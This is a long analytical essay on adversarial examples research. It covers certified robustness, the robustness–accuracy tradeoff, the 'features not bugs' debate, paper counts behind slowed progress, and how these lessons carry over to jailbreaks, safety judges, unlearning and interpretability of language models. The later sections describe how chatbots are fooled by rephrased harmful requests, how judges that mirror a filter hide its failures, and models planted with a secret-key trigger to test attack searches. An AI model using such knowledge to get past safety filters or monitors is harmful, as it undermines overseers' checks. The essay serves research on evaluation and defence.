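The proof works by finding the worst network consistent with the 99%. This network separates the classes with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, 2.33 standard deviations from the original image. If the attacker moves the image one standard deviation (0.25) towards the boundary, 91% of the noisy copies still fall on the correct side. That share drops to 63% after a move of 0.5 and to 50% after 0.58. Any other network with the same 99% classifies at least as large a share correctly after the same move. Since the real network could be the worst one, nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

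Other researchers had already used similar noise as a defence without a proof, and two groups had proved smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues proved the largest radius that this kind of argument can guarantee. A year later, *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalised the method and applied it to attackers who change the labels in the training data.

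The exact probabilities are unknown for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them. They used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the top class and another 100,000 to put a lower bound on its probability. Each certificate then has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The sample size also limits the radius. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is only about 0.95 even when the classifier assigns all 100,000 copies to the same class.

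Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated size. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues measured it on 500 ImageNet images:

| Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

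More noise allows larger radii but lowers clean accuracy. Certification was also slow, at 110 seconds per ImageNet image, so the standard validation set of 50,000 images would have taken about 64 days. A prediction without a certificate needed only 100 noisy copies of the image and 0.15 seconds.

These radii are small by the standards of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. A change of 8/255 to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has a length of

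√3,072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74

which is three times the 0.58 of the example. On a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same change per value has a length of about 12.2, roughly four times the largest radius in the table. Spread evenly over such a photograph, a change of length 0.58 alters each value by less than half a brightness step. The certificates are more useful against changes concentrated in a few pixels.

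### Why robust models may need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that learning to be robust can take far more examples than learning to be accurate. They studied a simple artificial problem with two classes, where each example is a list of d numbers scattered around a centre θ for one class and −θ for the other. They set the scatter so that a single training example is very likely to be enough for 99% clean accuracy.

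The number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with ε²√d, where ε is the perturbation budget and d is the input dimension. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d, no learning algorithm can do much better than guessing under attack. The constants are unspecified, so the theorem doesn't give the number of photographs a real network needs. But √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for the larger photograph, so the requirement grows about sevenfold between them, ignoring the logarithm.

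The gap arises because a classifier learned from one example has very noisy weights. On ordinary inputs, the errors in thousands of weights largely cancel. An attacker can make these errors add up by nudging each input value against the sign of its weight, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear model. Training on more examples averages out the noise in the weights, which leaves the attacker less to exploit.

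Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every value is black or white. Linear classifiers again needed many more training examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounded each value to black or white did not, because rounding undid the attack. MNIST digits are almost entirely black and white, and adding a rounding step gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness at a budget of 0.1. This helps explain why so many defences looked better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. It also shows that rounding can really protect a classifier when the original values are far from the threshold.

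On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified nearly all the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was about 87%, so it mostly failed to generalise on attacked images. A shortage of data was probably only part of the cause, since Rice and colleagues later gained about eight percentage points of accuracy under attack by stopping training early.

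The theory led quickly to practical work. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the error under attack into ordinary error and a stability part that requires no labels. Carmon and colleagues also saw that the stability part needs no labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues showed that enough unlabelled data can make robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning, and they used unlabelled data to improve adversarial training on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

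*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) found that extra training data can raise or lower a robust model's clean accuracy. The paper also cites a proof that more data can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models.

### When accuracy relies on fragile clues

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a problem where no amount of data can make a model both fully accurate and fully robust. Each example has one strong clue, either 1 or −1, that matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak clues that are each only slightly correlated with the label.

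Suppose a classifier averages 10,000 independent weak clues, each with a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each clue is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 moves the expected average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to about 0.1%. The same shift cannot flip the strong clue, so a classifier that uses only that clue keeps 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

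No classifier can have the best of both. To exceed 95% clean accuracy, it must sometimes trust the weak clues when they contradict the strong one. But an attacker can create exactly that contradiction in the 95% of cases where the strong clue is right. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error rate of δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ × 0.95 / 0.05 = 19δ

A clean accuracy of 96% therefore allows at most 76% robust accuracy, and 99% allows at most 19%.

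Real images may or may not behave like this. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training data was scarce, especially on MNIST, but reduced it on the full datasets. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. By one of its fitted curves, raising accuracy from 60% to 80% reduces the change an attacker needs by about two thirds. These results are consistent with the theorem but don't show that the conflict is unavoidable. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, Bartoldson and colleagues' model beats Mądry and colleagues' on both clean and robust accuracy, so the amount of clean accuracy lost to robustness is not fixed.

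Researchers still use the idea in other settings. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) describes a similar conflict for models that face new conditions after training. These models lose accuracy because they relied on shortcuts that worked only in the training environment. The paper proposes causal methods to identify the features that remain reliable.

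### Learning from images that look mislabelled

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known explanation of adversarial examples. A feature here is any pattern that a model can measure in an image, and it is useful if it correlates with the label. Ilyas and colleagues argued that photographs contain many useful features that people don't see and that small changes to the image can reverse. Training a model only for accuracy does not penalize it for using them.

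They tested this with training images that seem to have the wrong labels. They took a picture of a dog, for example, and changed it slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. The picture still looked like a dog, but they labelled it "cat". After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new network on the altered images with the new labels and tested it on unaltered images with the correct labels.

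| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most informative because, if every dog is relabelled "cat", a network that relies on what people see will learn to call dogs cats and will get almost every ordinary test image wrong. The 43.7% accuracy must therefore come largely from patterns in the tiny changes, and these patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs.

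In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to build a training set that contained mainly the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust network. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on the data, not only on the training method.

The online journal *Distill* then invited other researchers to respond. The overview, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), lists six comments. Two commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the experiment with relabelled images. No replication attempt failed, and the released code, models and data made replication much easier.

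*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) raised the concern that the altered images might contain faint traces of features that people do see. A simple model restricted to such features scored 23.5% after training on the randomly labelled images, so these features explain part of that result. After training on the version with fixed labels, the model scored 6.81%, which is below chance. Goh concluded that the fixed-label result was better supported.

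*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) posed a more serious challenge by constructing adversarial examples that lack useful features. Nakkiran's attack pushed an image towards the wrong class on one network while keeping it in the correct class on ten others. These images fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD images fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment, a network trained on his images classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, against 23.7% for one trained on PGD images. So some adversarial examples exploit only the flaws of one particular network.

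Nakkiran also showed that vulnerability can arise without any fragile features in the data. He trained a network to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with some of the labels wrong. A robust solution to this task exists, and the network was still robust after one pass through the data. By the end of training, however, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every image.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that adversarial examples can also be bugs. They defended the narrower thesis that useful but fragile features are at least partly responsible, so fixing bugs won't remove the problem. The evidence supports this thesis well, but not the broader claim in the title of their original paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*.

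The idea also reached philosophy. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) accepted that the features are useful and asked how science should treat patterns that people cannot recognise. Competing explanations remain, including superposition (*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, 2025), in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features interfere with one another.

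### Did conceptual work yield more per paper?

The best conceptual papers clearly contributed more than the typical defence paper. Schmidt and colleagues identified data as a bottleneck before extra images led to large gains on the leaderboard. Cohen and colleagues proved a result that others could extend, and Ilyas and colleagues devised an experiment that sceptics could repeat. A broken defence usually left little to build on, and many papers on variants of adversarial training reported gains that a better-tuned baseline could have matched.

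But it would be unfair to compare the best theoretical papers with typical attack and defence papers. Akhtar, Mian and colleagues (2021) report in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* that over 3,000 attack and defence papers had appeared since their previous survey, which covered work up to 2018. Nobody has made a matching count of theoretical papers and how many of them proved useful. Ilyas and colleagues mention many earlier explanations, such as the geometry of high-dimensional spaces and limits on computation, and say that these often fail to capture what happens in practice. The average explanation may have done little better than the average defence.

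Explanations also face an easier test than defences. One successful attack can refute a defence's numerical claim, but supporters of an explanation can narrow it when a counterexample appears, as Ilyas and colleagues did. Proofs are harder to dispute, but the theorems about data and accuracy concern artificial problems, and the certificates cover only small changes to the input.

Adversarial training, the most durable defence, counts against the value of theory. Mądry and colleagues supported it with experiments rather than a proof, and it has held up against later attacks. Tsipras and colleagues themselves called it the most successful approach so far.

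The theoretical and empirical work depended on each other. Mądry co-wrote the adversarial training paper and the papers led by Schmidt, Tsipras and Ilyas. Schmidt and colleagues needed an adversarially trained network to measure the gap on CIFAR-10, and Ilyas and colleagues needed one to build their robust training set. A year of theory was probably more useful than another untested defence, but part of its value came from adversarial training, an empirical method that had survived re-testing.

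## Paper counts and the explanations for slow progress

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 14 points between the end of 2019 and mid-2024, while the number of papers on adversarial examples grew roughly tenfold. Progress may have been slow because the field became too crowded, because researchers tested defences badly, or because the problem was too hard or not worth solving. Each explanation implies a different starting point for the trouble, so the dates help to choose between them.

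### What the totals count

Most of the published totals trace back to one list, which Carlini compiled from a large public archive of preprints. Carlini (2018) linked to it from a reading guide for newcomers. When he last updated the guide, in November 2019, he described the list as unfiltered and said it had "1000+" papers. The list stopped updating in September 2025, and Waseda University's *New pages* gives its final length.

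| Date | Papers so far | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | over 1,000 | Carlini's reading guide |
| Late 2020 | over 2,000 | RobustBench website |
| October 2021 | over 3,000 | Croce and colleagues |
| 2024 | almost 10,000 | *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* |
| September 2025 | 13,697 | Waseda University |

Growth rates calculated from these round figures are only rough. The total grew by about 1,000 in the year to October 2021, and then by more than 2,000 a year until Carlini's talk.

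Waseda University now continues the list with a text classifier trained on Carlini's entries. The classifier added 2,806 papers between mid-September 2025 and 1 September 2026, so the topic still produces nearly 3,000 a year. Its threshold is low, since it keeps any preprint that scores 40% or more, and only 40 of the 226 papers from August 2026 score at least 90%. That month's titles cover malware detectors, chest X-rays, automated trading, robots that obey instructions on a piece of paper, and ways to make chatbots answer questions they should refuse.

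Few of these papers try to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the search behind AutoAdvExBench, only about one in six papers on adversarial machine learning looked as if it might propose a defence. Carlini blurred the distinction between the whole field and work on defences in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* when he cited "almost 10,000 papers" in connection with the single problem of making image classifiers robust.

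### Accuracy gained per thousand papers

In spring 2018 the best robust accuracy was 44.04%. It had reached 65.87% by October 2020, when some 2,000 papers existed, and 73.71% by July 2024, after roughly 8,000 more. Dividing the gains by the papers gives:

(65.87 − 44.04) / 2 ≈ 10.9 points per 1,000 papers

(73.71 − 65.87) / 8 ≈ 1.0 point per 1,000 papers

The gain per paper therefore fell about elevenfold. Measured against the ceiling near 90% that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, the share of the remaining gap that the field closed in each period was:

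(65.87 − 44.04) / (90 − 44.04) ≈ 47%

(73.71 − 65.87) / (90 − 65.87) ≈ 32%

These look much more alike, but the later period had about four times as many papers. The share of the remaining gap closed per 1,000 papers fell from about 28% to about 5%.

The result also depends on the unit of effort. Between November 2019 and late 2020, the total doubled from about 1,000 to 2,000 papers and the record rose by 6.3 points. As the total grew from 2,000 to 10,000 papers, or 2.3 doublings, the record rose by an average of 3.4 points per doubling. Returns per doubling therefore fell by only about half. Measuring effort in doublings would suit a field in which every advance takes the same percentage increase in effort.

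These figures are averages that weight every paper equally, although the record depends on very few. They don't measure the marginal return, which is the accuracy that one more paper would have added. On the late-2020 RobustBench leaderboard, Gowal and colleagues' best model scored 65.87% and the best model from any other team scored 60.65%. Without that paper the record would have been about five points lower, whereas removing a paper from the bottom half of the table would not have changed it, unless that paper had given someone else an idea.

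The mix of papers probably changed as well, since many recent titles concern chatbots and robots that hardly anyone was attacking in 2018. Suppose half of the first 2,000 papers proposed defences, but only one in six of the next 8,000 did. The gain per 1,000 defence papers would then have fallen from about 22 points to 6, which is less than fourfold. The first fraction is a guess, because nobody seems to have counted the defences in each period.

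The number of papers increased, but the later records also used hundreds of millions of synthetic images and far more computing power, which account for much of the last eight points of improvement. The calculation supports the claim that the record rose much less per published paper after 2020, but it can't be used to predict what a particular new paper would achieve.

### The failures came before the crowd

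Any explanation has to account for two separate facts, that so many published defences failed and that the best robust accuracy rose more slowly after 2020. Crowding may have prolonged the failures, but it didn't start them. The ten detection schemes that Carlini and Wagner defeated in 2017 came from the first seven papers on the subject, before it was crowded. Seven of the nine defences from ICLR failed a year later. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) counted 18 defences that re-testers had shown by July 2018 to be weaker than claimed, and put the number of recent papers working under the same basic rules at "well over fifty".

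The timing fits the slowdown better, because the record began to rise more slowly just as the number of papers per year was climbing. The same timing would also fit any explanation in which the easy gains come first.

*Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) is the best outside evidence that size itself can slow a field. Chu and Evans suggest that when papers arrive faster than people can read them, readers and reviewers judge each one by its relation to famous earlier work, so unfamiliar ideas fare badly. New ideas also compete with one another for attention. They compare this to dropping sand on a pile, where a grain dropped after the pile has settled occasionally sets off an avalanche across all of it, but grains dropped in quick succession cause small slides that interfere with each other.

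They tested the theory on 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers, published between 1960 and 2014 in 241 subjects. In a subject with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers has a correlation of only 0.25 with the next year's ranking. At 100,000 papers a year the correlation is 0.74, so the same papers remain the most cited. New papers are also less likely to disrupt a larger field. Roughly, a paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. The share of papers that are disruptive is 49% at 1,000 papers a year, 27% at 10,000 and 13% at 100,000.

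Adversarial examples research has some of these symptoms. Croce and colleagues observed in 2021 that the best leaderboard entries were still variants of adversarial training. Researchers also tested new attacks so often on the same two sets of public models, Mądry and colleagues' and TRADES, that some attacks may have been overfitted to them. But the field would look the same if adversarial training were simply the best method anyone had found.

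The effect also looks too small to explain an elevenfold fall in gain per paper. A topic with 3,000 papers a year is small by the standards of Chu and Evans's study. Interpolating between the published points on their curve suggests that growth from 1,000 to 3,000 papers a year would lower the disruptive share from 49% to about 38%. Disruption and robust accuracy are different things, so this comparison is only rough.

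Age could also explain some of the pattern, because subjects tend to grow as they get older. Chu and Evans tried to separate the two effects in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*. They found that a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing, but they concede that they can't directly rule out age as the cause. More convincingly, they also found that the same researcher cites the most famous papers more often when their field is larger. Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. The most-cited paper in molecular biology was published in 1976 and has ranked first since 1982, yet Chu and Evans admit that nobody would call the field stagnant.

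### Weak tests and scarce reviewers

After breaking thirteen more defences with three colleagues, Carlini wrote the essay *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020). He wrote that he had expected the answer to be "undeniably", but he ended the essay without giving one.

Carlini blamed the continuing failures on three things. Testing a defence properly is difficult, particularly for people from machine learning who aren't used to thinking like attackers. There are too few qualified reviewers. Authors have little reason to try hard to break their own defences, because someone who spends six months building one and then breaks it has nothing to publish.

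Crowding could do harm through a shortage of reviewers. According to Carlini, the latest ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences had each received between 50 and 100 defences. If 2% of submissions reach no reviewer who can judge the attack, the chance that at least one goes unchecked is 18% with 10 submissions and 78% with 75. A large field is therefore likely to have some embarrassing papers at its top conferences, even if nearly all submissions get a competent review. But the share of bad papers rises only if submissions outgrow the supply of experts, and Carlini doesn't say whether the shortage was getting worse.

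He also thought reviewers favored the wrong papers. They kept rejecting good papers that defended against a deliberately limited attacker, while accepting papers that claimed strong results against every kind of attacker. In his view, such claims are basically always wrong.

Weak testing was there from the start and explains the failures very well, but it explains the slowdown less well. A much better test, AutoAttack, became freely available in 2020. If bad testing had been the main obstacle, the record should have risen faster afterwards, but it rose more slowly. Bad tests must still have wasted a lot of people's time on ideas that didn't work.

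### A problem that may be too hard

In his talk to alignment researchers, Carlini suggested that the field may have chosen "too hard of a problem". The attacker sees the entire model and may change any pixel. His explanation fits the slowdown and has other support. Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can require far more data than ordinary accuracy, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance with current methods would take an impractical amount of computing. The quick gains before 2020 are consistent with this explanation, because much of the improvement came from better training settings and extra images, and a field can run out of such improvements.

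Carlini's 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, compared the field with two others, one of which was image generation. Between 2014 and 2022, image generators improved so much that they could produce a picture of a corgi in sunglasses riding a bike through Times Square from a short description, while adversarial examples were about as easy to make in 2022 as in 2013. Image generation was a popular research topic in those years, so this comparison also counts against crowding as a sufficient cause of slow progress.

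The other comparison was with symmetric-key cryptography, in which both sides share a secret key. Cryptographers also face attackers who know the whole design, yet by Carlini's account they took less than six years to arrive at AES, a standard cipher that he calls "basically perfect". So a clever, well-informed attacker isn't enough to make a problem hopeless. But I expect it matters a great deal that a cipher's designer may choose any scrambling function that works. An image classifier has to match people's judgments of what is in a picture, and nobody can write that function down.

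In the same slides, Carlini names certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that surprised him most. On one slide he compares "six years of researchers" training robust networks with "one diffusion model", an image generator not built for defence. The later CIFAR-10 records also relied on synthetic images from image generators. If progress on a hard problem depends on tools from other fields, more papers on the problem itself will do little to speed up progress.

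### An unrealistic game

Gilmer and colleagues argued that the field had chosen its problem badly. Their criticism carries some weight because one of them was Ian Goodfellow, who had helped define the problem in 2014. Under the standard rules, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only by a small mathematical distance. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no convincing example.

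Papers on defences often mentioned altered stop signs that could fool self-driving cars. An attacker who wants to cause a crash can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and a safe car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers won't mind. A spammer makes an image from scratch instead of altering an existing one. The distance measure is also a poor guide to what people notice, since moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change.

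They also described an attack in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the model gets one wrong. Mądry and colleagues' defence makes a model more vulnerable to this attack because it lowers accuracy on clean images. Their robust CIFAR-10 model, with 87.14% clean accuracy, makes a mistake about once in 8 images, compared with about once in 19 for an ordinary network with 94.78%.

In one experiment, Gilmer and colleagues tested Mądry and colleagues' model for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. They left each digit alone and changed only the background, by as much as they liked. Accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a random line across the image also fooled the model, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model. Mądry and colleagues had never claimed that their model would resist such changes, so the experiment doesn't refute their claims,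 but people could still read every digit.

The paper records Goodfellow's disagreement with his co-authors on some points. He argued that the number of errors on ordinary images matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, so developers should estimate how often attackers will be present. In one example, a defence was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. He also defended small changes as a subject for basic research. He and his colleagues had originally intended them as a toy problem that would be easy to score, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues concluded that the best solutions had mostly optimised the score directly and did not seem to carry over.

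The dates fit this explanation, since the rules existed before the field became crowded. A bad choice of problem explains why higher robust accuracy did little for security. But it doesn't explain why the accuracy rose so slowly, because an unrealistic problem can still be easy to solve.

The choice of problem may help to explain the other troubles, though. Gilmer and colleagues warned that a score so hard to compute exactly invites repeated cycles of claims and refutations. They also noted that clear, measurable rules make follow-up papers easy to write, which may be why the problem drew so many researchers.

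### Carlini's advice to alignment researchers

Carlini's talk applies this history to alignment. A chatbot may refuse a harmful request that is worded plainly but comply when someone rephrases it, so it looks aligned in ordinary use but fails in the worst case. Carlini thinks the worst case matters even without a real attacker, because if someone trying to make a system misbehave can't do it, the system is very unlikely to misbehave by accident.

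His main advice in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* is to avoid any problem that can't be solved without solving adversarial examples, because he expects such attempts to fail. Getting one model to recognise every harmful output of another, whatever the input, would be a problem of this kind, but a plan that can tolerate occasional misses might not depend on solving it.

He expects alignment researchers to have a harder time than his own field did. For images, the goal is for the model to return the original label, which is easy to write as a formula. Nobody has a formula that equals 1 whenever a model explains how to build a bomb and 0 otherwise. Researchers use substitutes, such as the probability that the reply begins by agreeing to help, but a model that passes this test may still answer a differently worded question. Text is also made of separate units, so an attacker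 can't change it in arbitrarily small steps along a gradient.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI asked whether text might be easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might, because there are far fewer possible inputs, but worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence worked. He said he could find out within two days whether an image defence works, and doubted that anyone could do this for a language model.

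Carlini knows very well how defences fail because he spent years breaking them, though that work has exposed him to more bad defences than good ones. By his own account, he was among the people in the room who knew least about alignment. His statement that robust accuracy has "plateaued" since 2020 is too strong, because errors under attack had fallen from 34% to 26% by July 2024. He is right that the field fell well short of its earlier trend, which he says would have led to robust accuracy of about 90% by the time of the talk. That figure is an extrapolation and is unrelated to Bartoldson and colleagues' ceiling. He has been more positive elsewhere. In 2020 he wrote that he believed in the research direction, and in the 2022 slides he answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether the field had made zero progress.

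Carlini's advice depends on his view that the problem was too hard. If poor testing had caused the slowdown, the lesson would be to test better and carry on. The evidence since 2020 favours his view, so the advice is sensible for alignment projects that need a model to withstand every possible input. It is much less relevant to crowded topics without that requirement.

### The case that the work had value

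Croce and colleagues defend research on robustness to small changes. They call this robustness "necessary but not sufficient" and note that other researchers have used it for purposes that have little to do with attackers, such as adapting models to new tasks, making networks easier to interpret and stabilising the training of image generators. Croce and colleagues' public collection of more than 80 models lets people try a new attack on many defences at once.

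They acknowledge that many robust models are worse at detecting images that belong to none of their classes. The models' confidence is also too low, with an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, compared with 4 for an ordinary model, although a simple rescaling removes much of the gap. Robust models also remain less accurate on clean images, and *VanillaBench* finds this loss especially large on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100.

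This is good evidence that robust models turned out to be useful, although Croce and colleagues have an interest in saying so because they built the benchmark. It is weaker evidence that the typical paper was useful. Croce and colleagues describe the best models of 2021 as adversarial training improved by extra data, early stopping and weight averaging, and a handful of the 3,000 papers would have been enough to produce those methods.

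## Whether the pattern recurs in language-model safety and interpretability

Carlini predicted in his talk that alignment researchers would have a harder time than his own field did. He and three colleagues have since argued in detail, in *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), that research on attacks against language models deals with problems that are harder to define, solve and evaluate than small changes to images. Their 2025 draft was called *Adversarial ML problems are getting harder to solve and to evaluate*, and the version published at ICML in 2026 has the harsher subtitle "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress".

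Carlini and Tramèr may be inclined to expect failure after breaking so many image defences, but a separate group reached a similar view independently. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, compared the two bodies of research roughly as follows:

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
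| A successful attack | causes a wrong label | causes a reply that someone judges harmful |
| Automated attacks | generally reliable | weak |
| Access to the model | usually full | often only through a company's service |
| Limits on the attacker | a fixed budget, such as 8/255 | usually none |
| Test framework | shared | differs between papers |

### When the judge has the same blind spots

Because "harmful" has no formal definition, researchers usually have another language model judge the replies. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if it contains nothing harmful.

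Judges can also make a defence look better than it is. Suppose a model produces 100 harmful replies and the defence, a filter, blocks 80 of them. If the judge works in much the same way as the filter, it will detect the same 80 and miss the same 20. Because the filter blocks every reply the judge would have flagged, the measured failure rate is 0%, while the true rate is 20%. As with gradient masking, the failures remain but the test doesn't detect them.

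Some old safeguards against bad tests don't work for language models either. If an image defence survived an attack with no limits, that suggested the test was faulty. Schwinn and colleagues note that automated attacks on language models often fail even with no limits and no added defence, so surviving one no longer points to a faulty test. Both groups cite evidence from 2024 that people found weaknesses better than automated methods did, though much more capable models have appeared since.

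Commercial models add another problem, because companies update them without saying what changed. Some became resistant to an attack soon after it was published, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the model itself had improved or the company had added a filter.

Schwinn and colleagues expected few outsiders to re-test language-model defences, because the work is expensive and brings little reward. Some have done it anyway, and a 2025 re-evaluation of twelve defences found most far weaker than reported.

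### Unlearning, before and after language models

Machine unlearning, which means removing something a trained model has learned, was once a precise problem. If someone wanted a photograph removed, the developer had to produce a model indistinguishable from one trained without it. Retraining without the photograph achieves this by definition, and a tester can compare the model produced by any quicker method with the retrained one.

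With language models, developers instead want to remove whole topics, such as the contents of the Harry Potter books or all dangerous knowledge about biological weapons. Rando and colleagues explain that the old definition doesn't carry over because it is unclear which documents to leave out when training the comparison model. A model can learn much of the plot of Harry Potter from encyclopedia articles and reviews, so leaving out the books would not be enough, but leaving out every page that mentions them would remove a lot of other knowledge too. Training even one comparison model can also cost millions of dollars.

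The boundary of the topic is also unclear, because some facts about biological weapons are also part of ordinary biology and virology. Developers want a model that knows nothing useful about the weapons but remains expert in those fields. Researchers have also made the task harder by assuming an attacker who can alter the model's weights as well as its input.

When a model doesn't produce information it was trained to unlearn, the test is as inconclusive as any failed attack. The model may have lost the knowledge, or the tester may have asked in the wrong way. Several studies found that the knowledge remained in the weights after a model stopped producing it. Unlearning can also damage unrelated abilities or make a model leak more private training data.

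This is good evidence that the problems have become harder to define, because the older version of unlearning had exact solutions. It is weaker evidence that research has stalled. Rando and colleagues list seven kinds of difficulty and find six of them in unlearning, but they rely on their own judgment and don't track results over time.

### Four objections

The most sympathetic of the four objections Rando and colleagues answer is that researchers have moved beyond toy problems, so the extra difficulty comes from working on real security. Gilmer and colleagues had asked for more or less this shift in 2018. Rando and colleagues agree that real vulnerabilities are worth studying, but argue that a field that can't solve carefully limited problems has little chance of solving vaguer ones. That doesn't quite follow, since a practical system may tolerate occasional failures that would count against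 it in a worst-case test.

Other researchers think chatbots may be easier to defend than image classifiers, because a chatbot only has to avoid certain content in every context, while a classifier has to label all cats, and nothing else, as "cat". Rando and colleagues reply that the same content can take many forms. They add that defences which look for warning signs in a model's internal state resemble the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017.

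A third view is that several layers of safeguards can make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that these layers have protected users, but worry that outsiders can't properly test systems that are so complicated and secret.

Many people think the field is making progress because newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues concede that this may be true on average but say that worst-case security has barely improved. Their subtitle therefore overstates their argument, which is mostly that progress is hard to measure and that the worst case remains bad.

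Schwinn and colleagues are more positive about defences that use separate classifiers to check a language model's inputs and outputs. A second system can examine the content of a written reply, whereas an image classifier returns only a label, which leaves almost nothing to check. They report strong experimental results for such classifiers and cite a 2025 paper that describes thousands of hours of attempts to defeat them. Rando and colleagues cite the same paper as an example of complex systems that are hard to evaluate. Both views can be right, because the classifiers can make misuse succeed less often without guaranteeing that it will always fail.

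### Smaller problems with checkable answers

Schwinn and colleagues blame the slow progress on image robustness largely on researchers who pursued better scores without testing them rigorously. This diagnosis is only partly convincing, since the CIFAR-10 record rose more slowly after AutoAttack made better testing easy. Their proposals would still keep people from building on wrong results.

They suggest that researchers test one narrow kind of behaviour at a time, such as whether a model uses slurs, which software can detect much more reliably than harm in general. They also want shared leaderboards and more work on open models that don't change between papers.

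Their most useful idea may be a test with a known answer. A developer trains a model to keep a key secret unless the input contains a particular phrase, and researchers test whether an automated search can find a way to get the key. Since at least one way exists, a search that finds none has missed it. If a method succeeds on 30 of 100 such models, its detection rate is 30%. Nobody knew this rate for image defences. The rate for planted weaknesses may differ from the rate for natural ones.

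Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that simplified problems can lead researchers away from real ones. Image models that resisted small pixel changes still failed on simple color changes and bad weather. People also found several weaknesses in chatbots by studying the full systems. Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper should state whether it documents a real vulnerability or studies a simplified problem to improve understanding, and that reviewers should judge it accordingly.

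### A field without an attacker

All this work involves attackers, so it could have the same problems as adversarial examples research only because security is hard. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is a better test of whether the pattern extends beyond security.

A language model represents each word or word fragment internally as a list of numbers, called activations. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from 2024, uses 2,304 of them at each layer. A single number often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes the list hard to read. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a combination of many more "features", only a few of which are active at once:

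x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a fixed direction and each z says how strongly that feature is active. Training in the standard version minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (|z₁| + … + |zₘ|)

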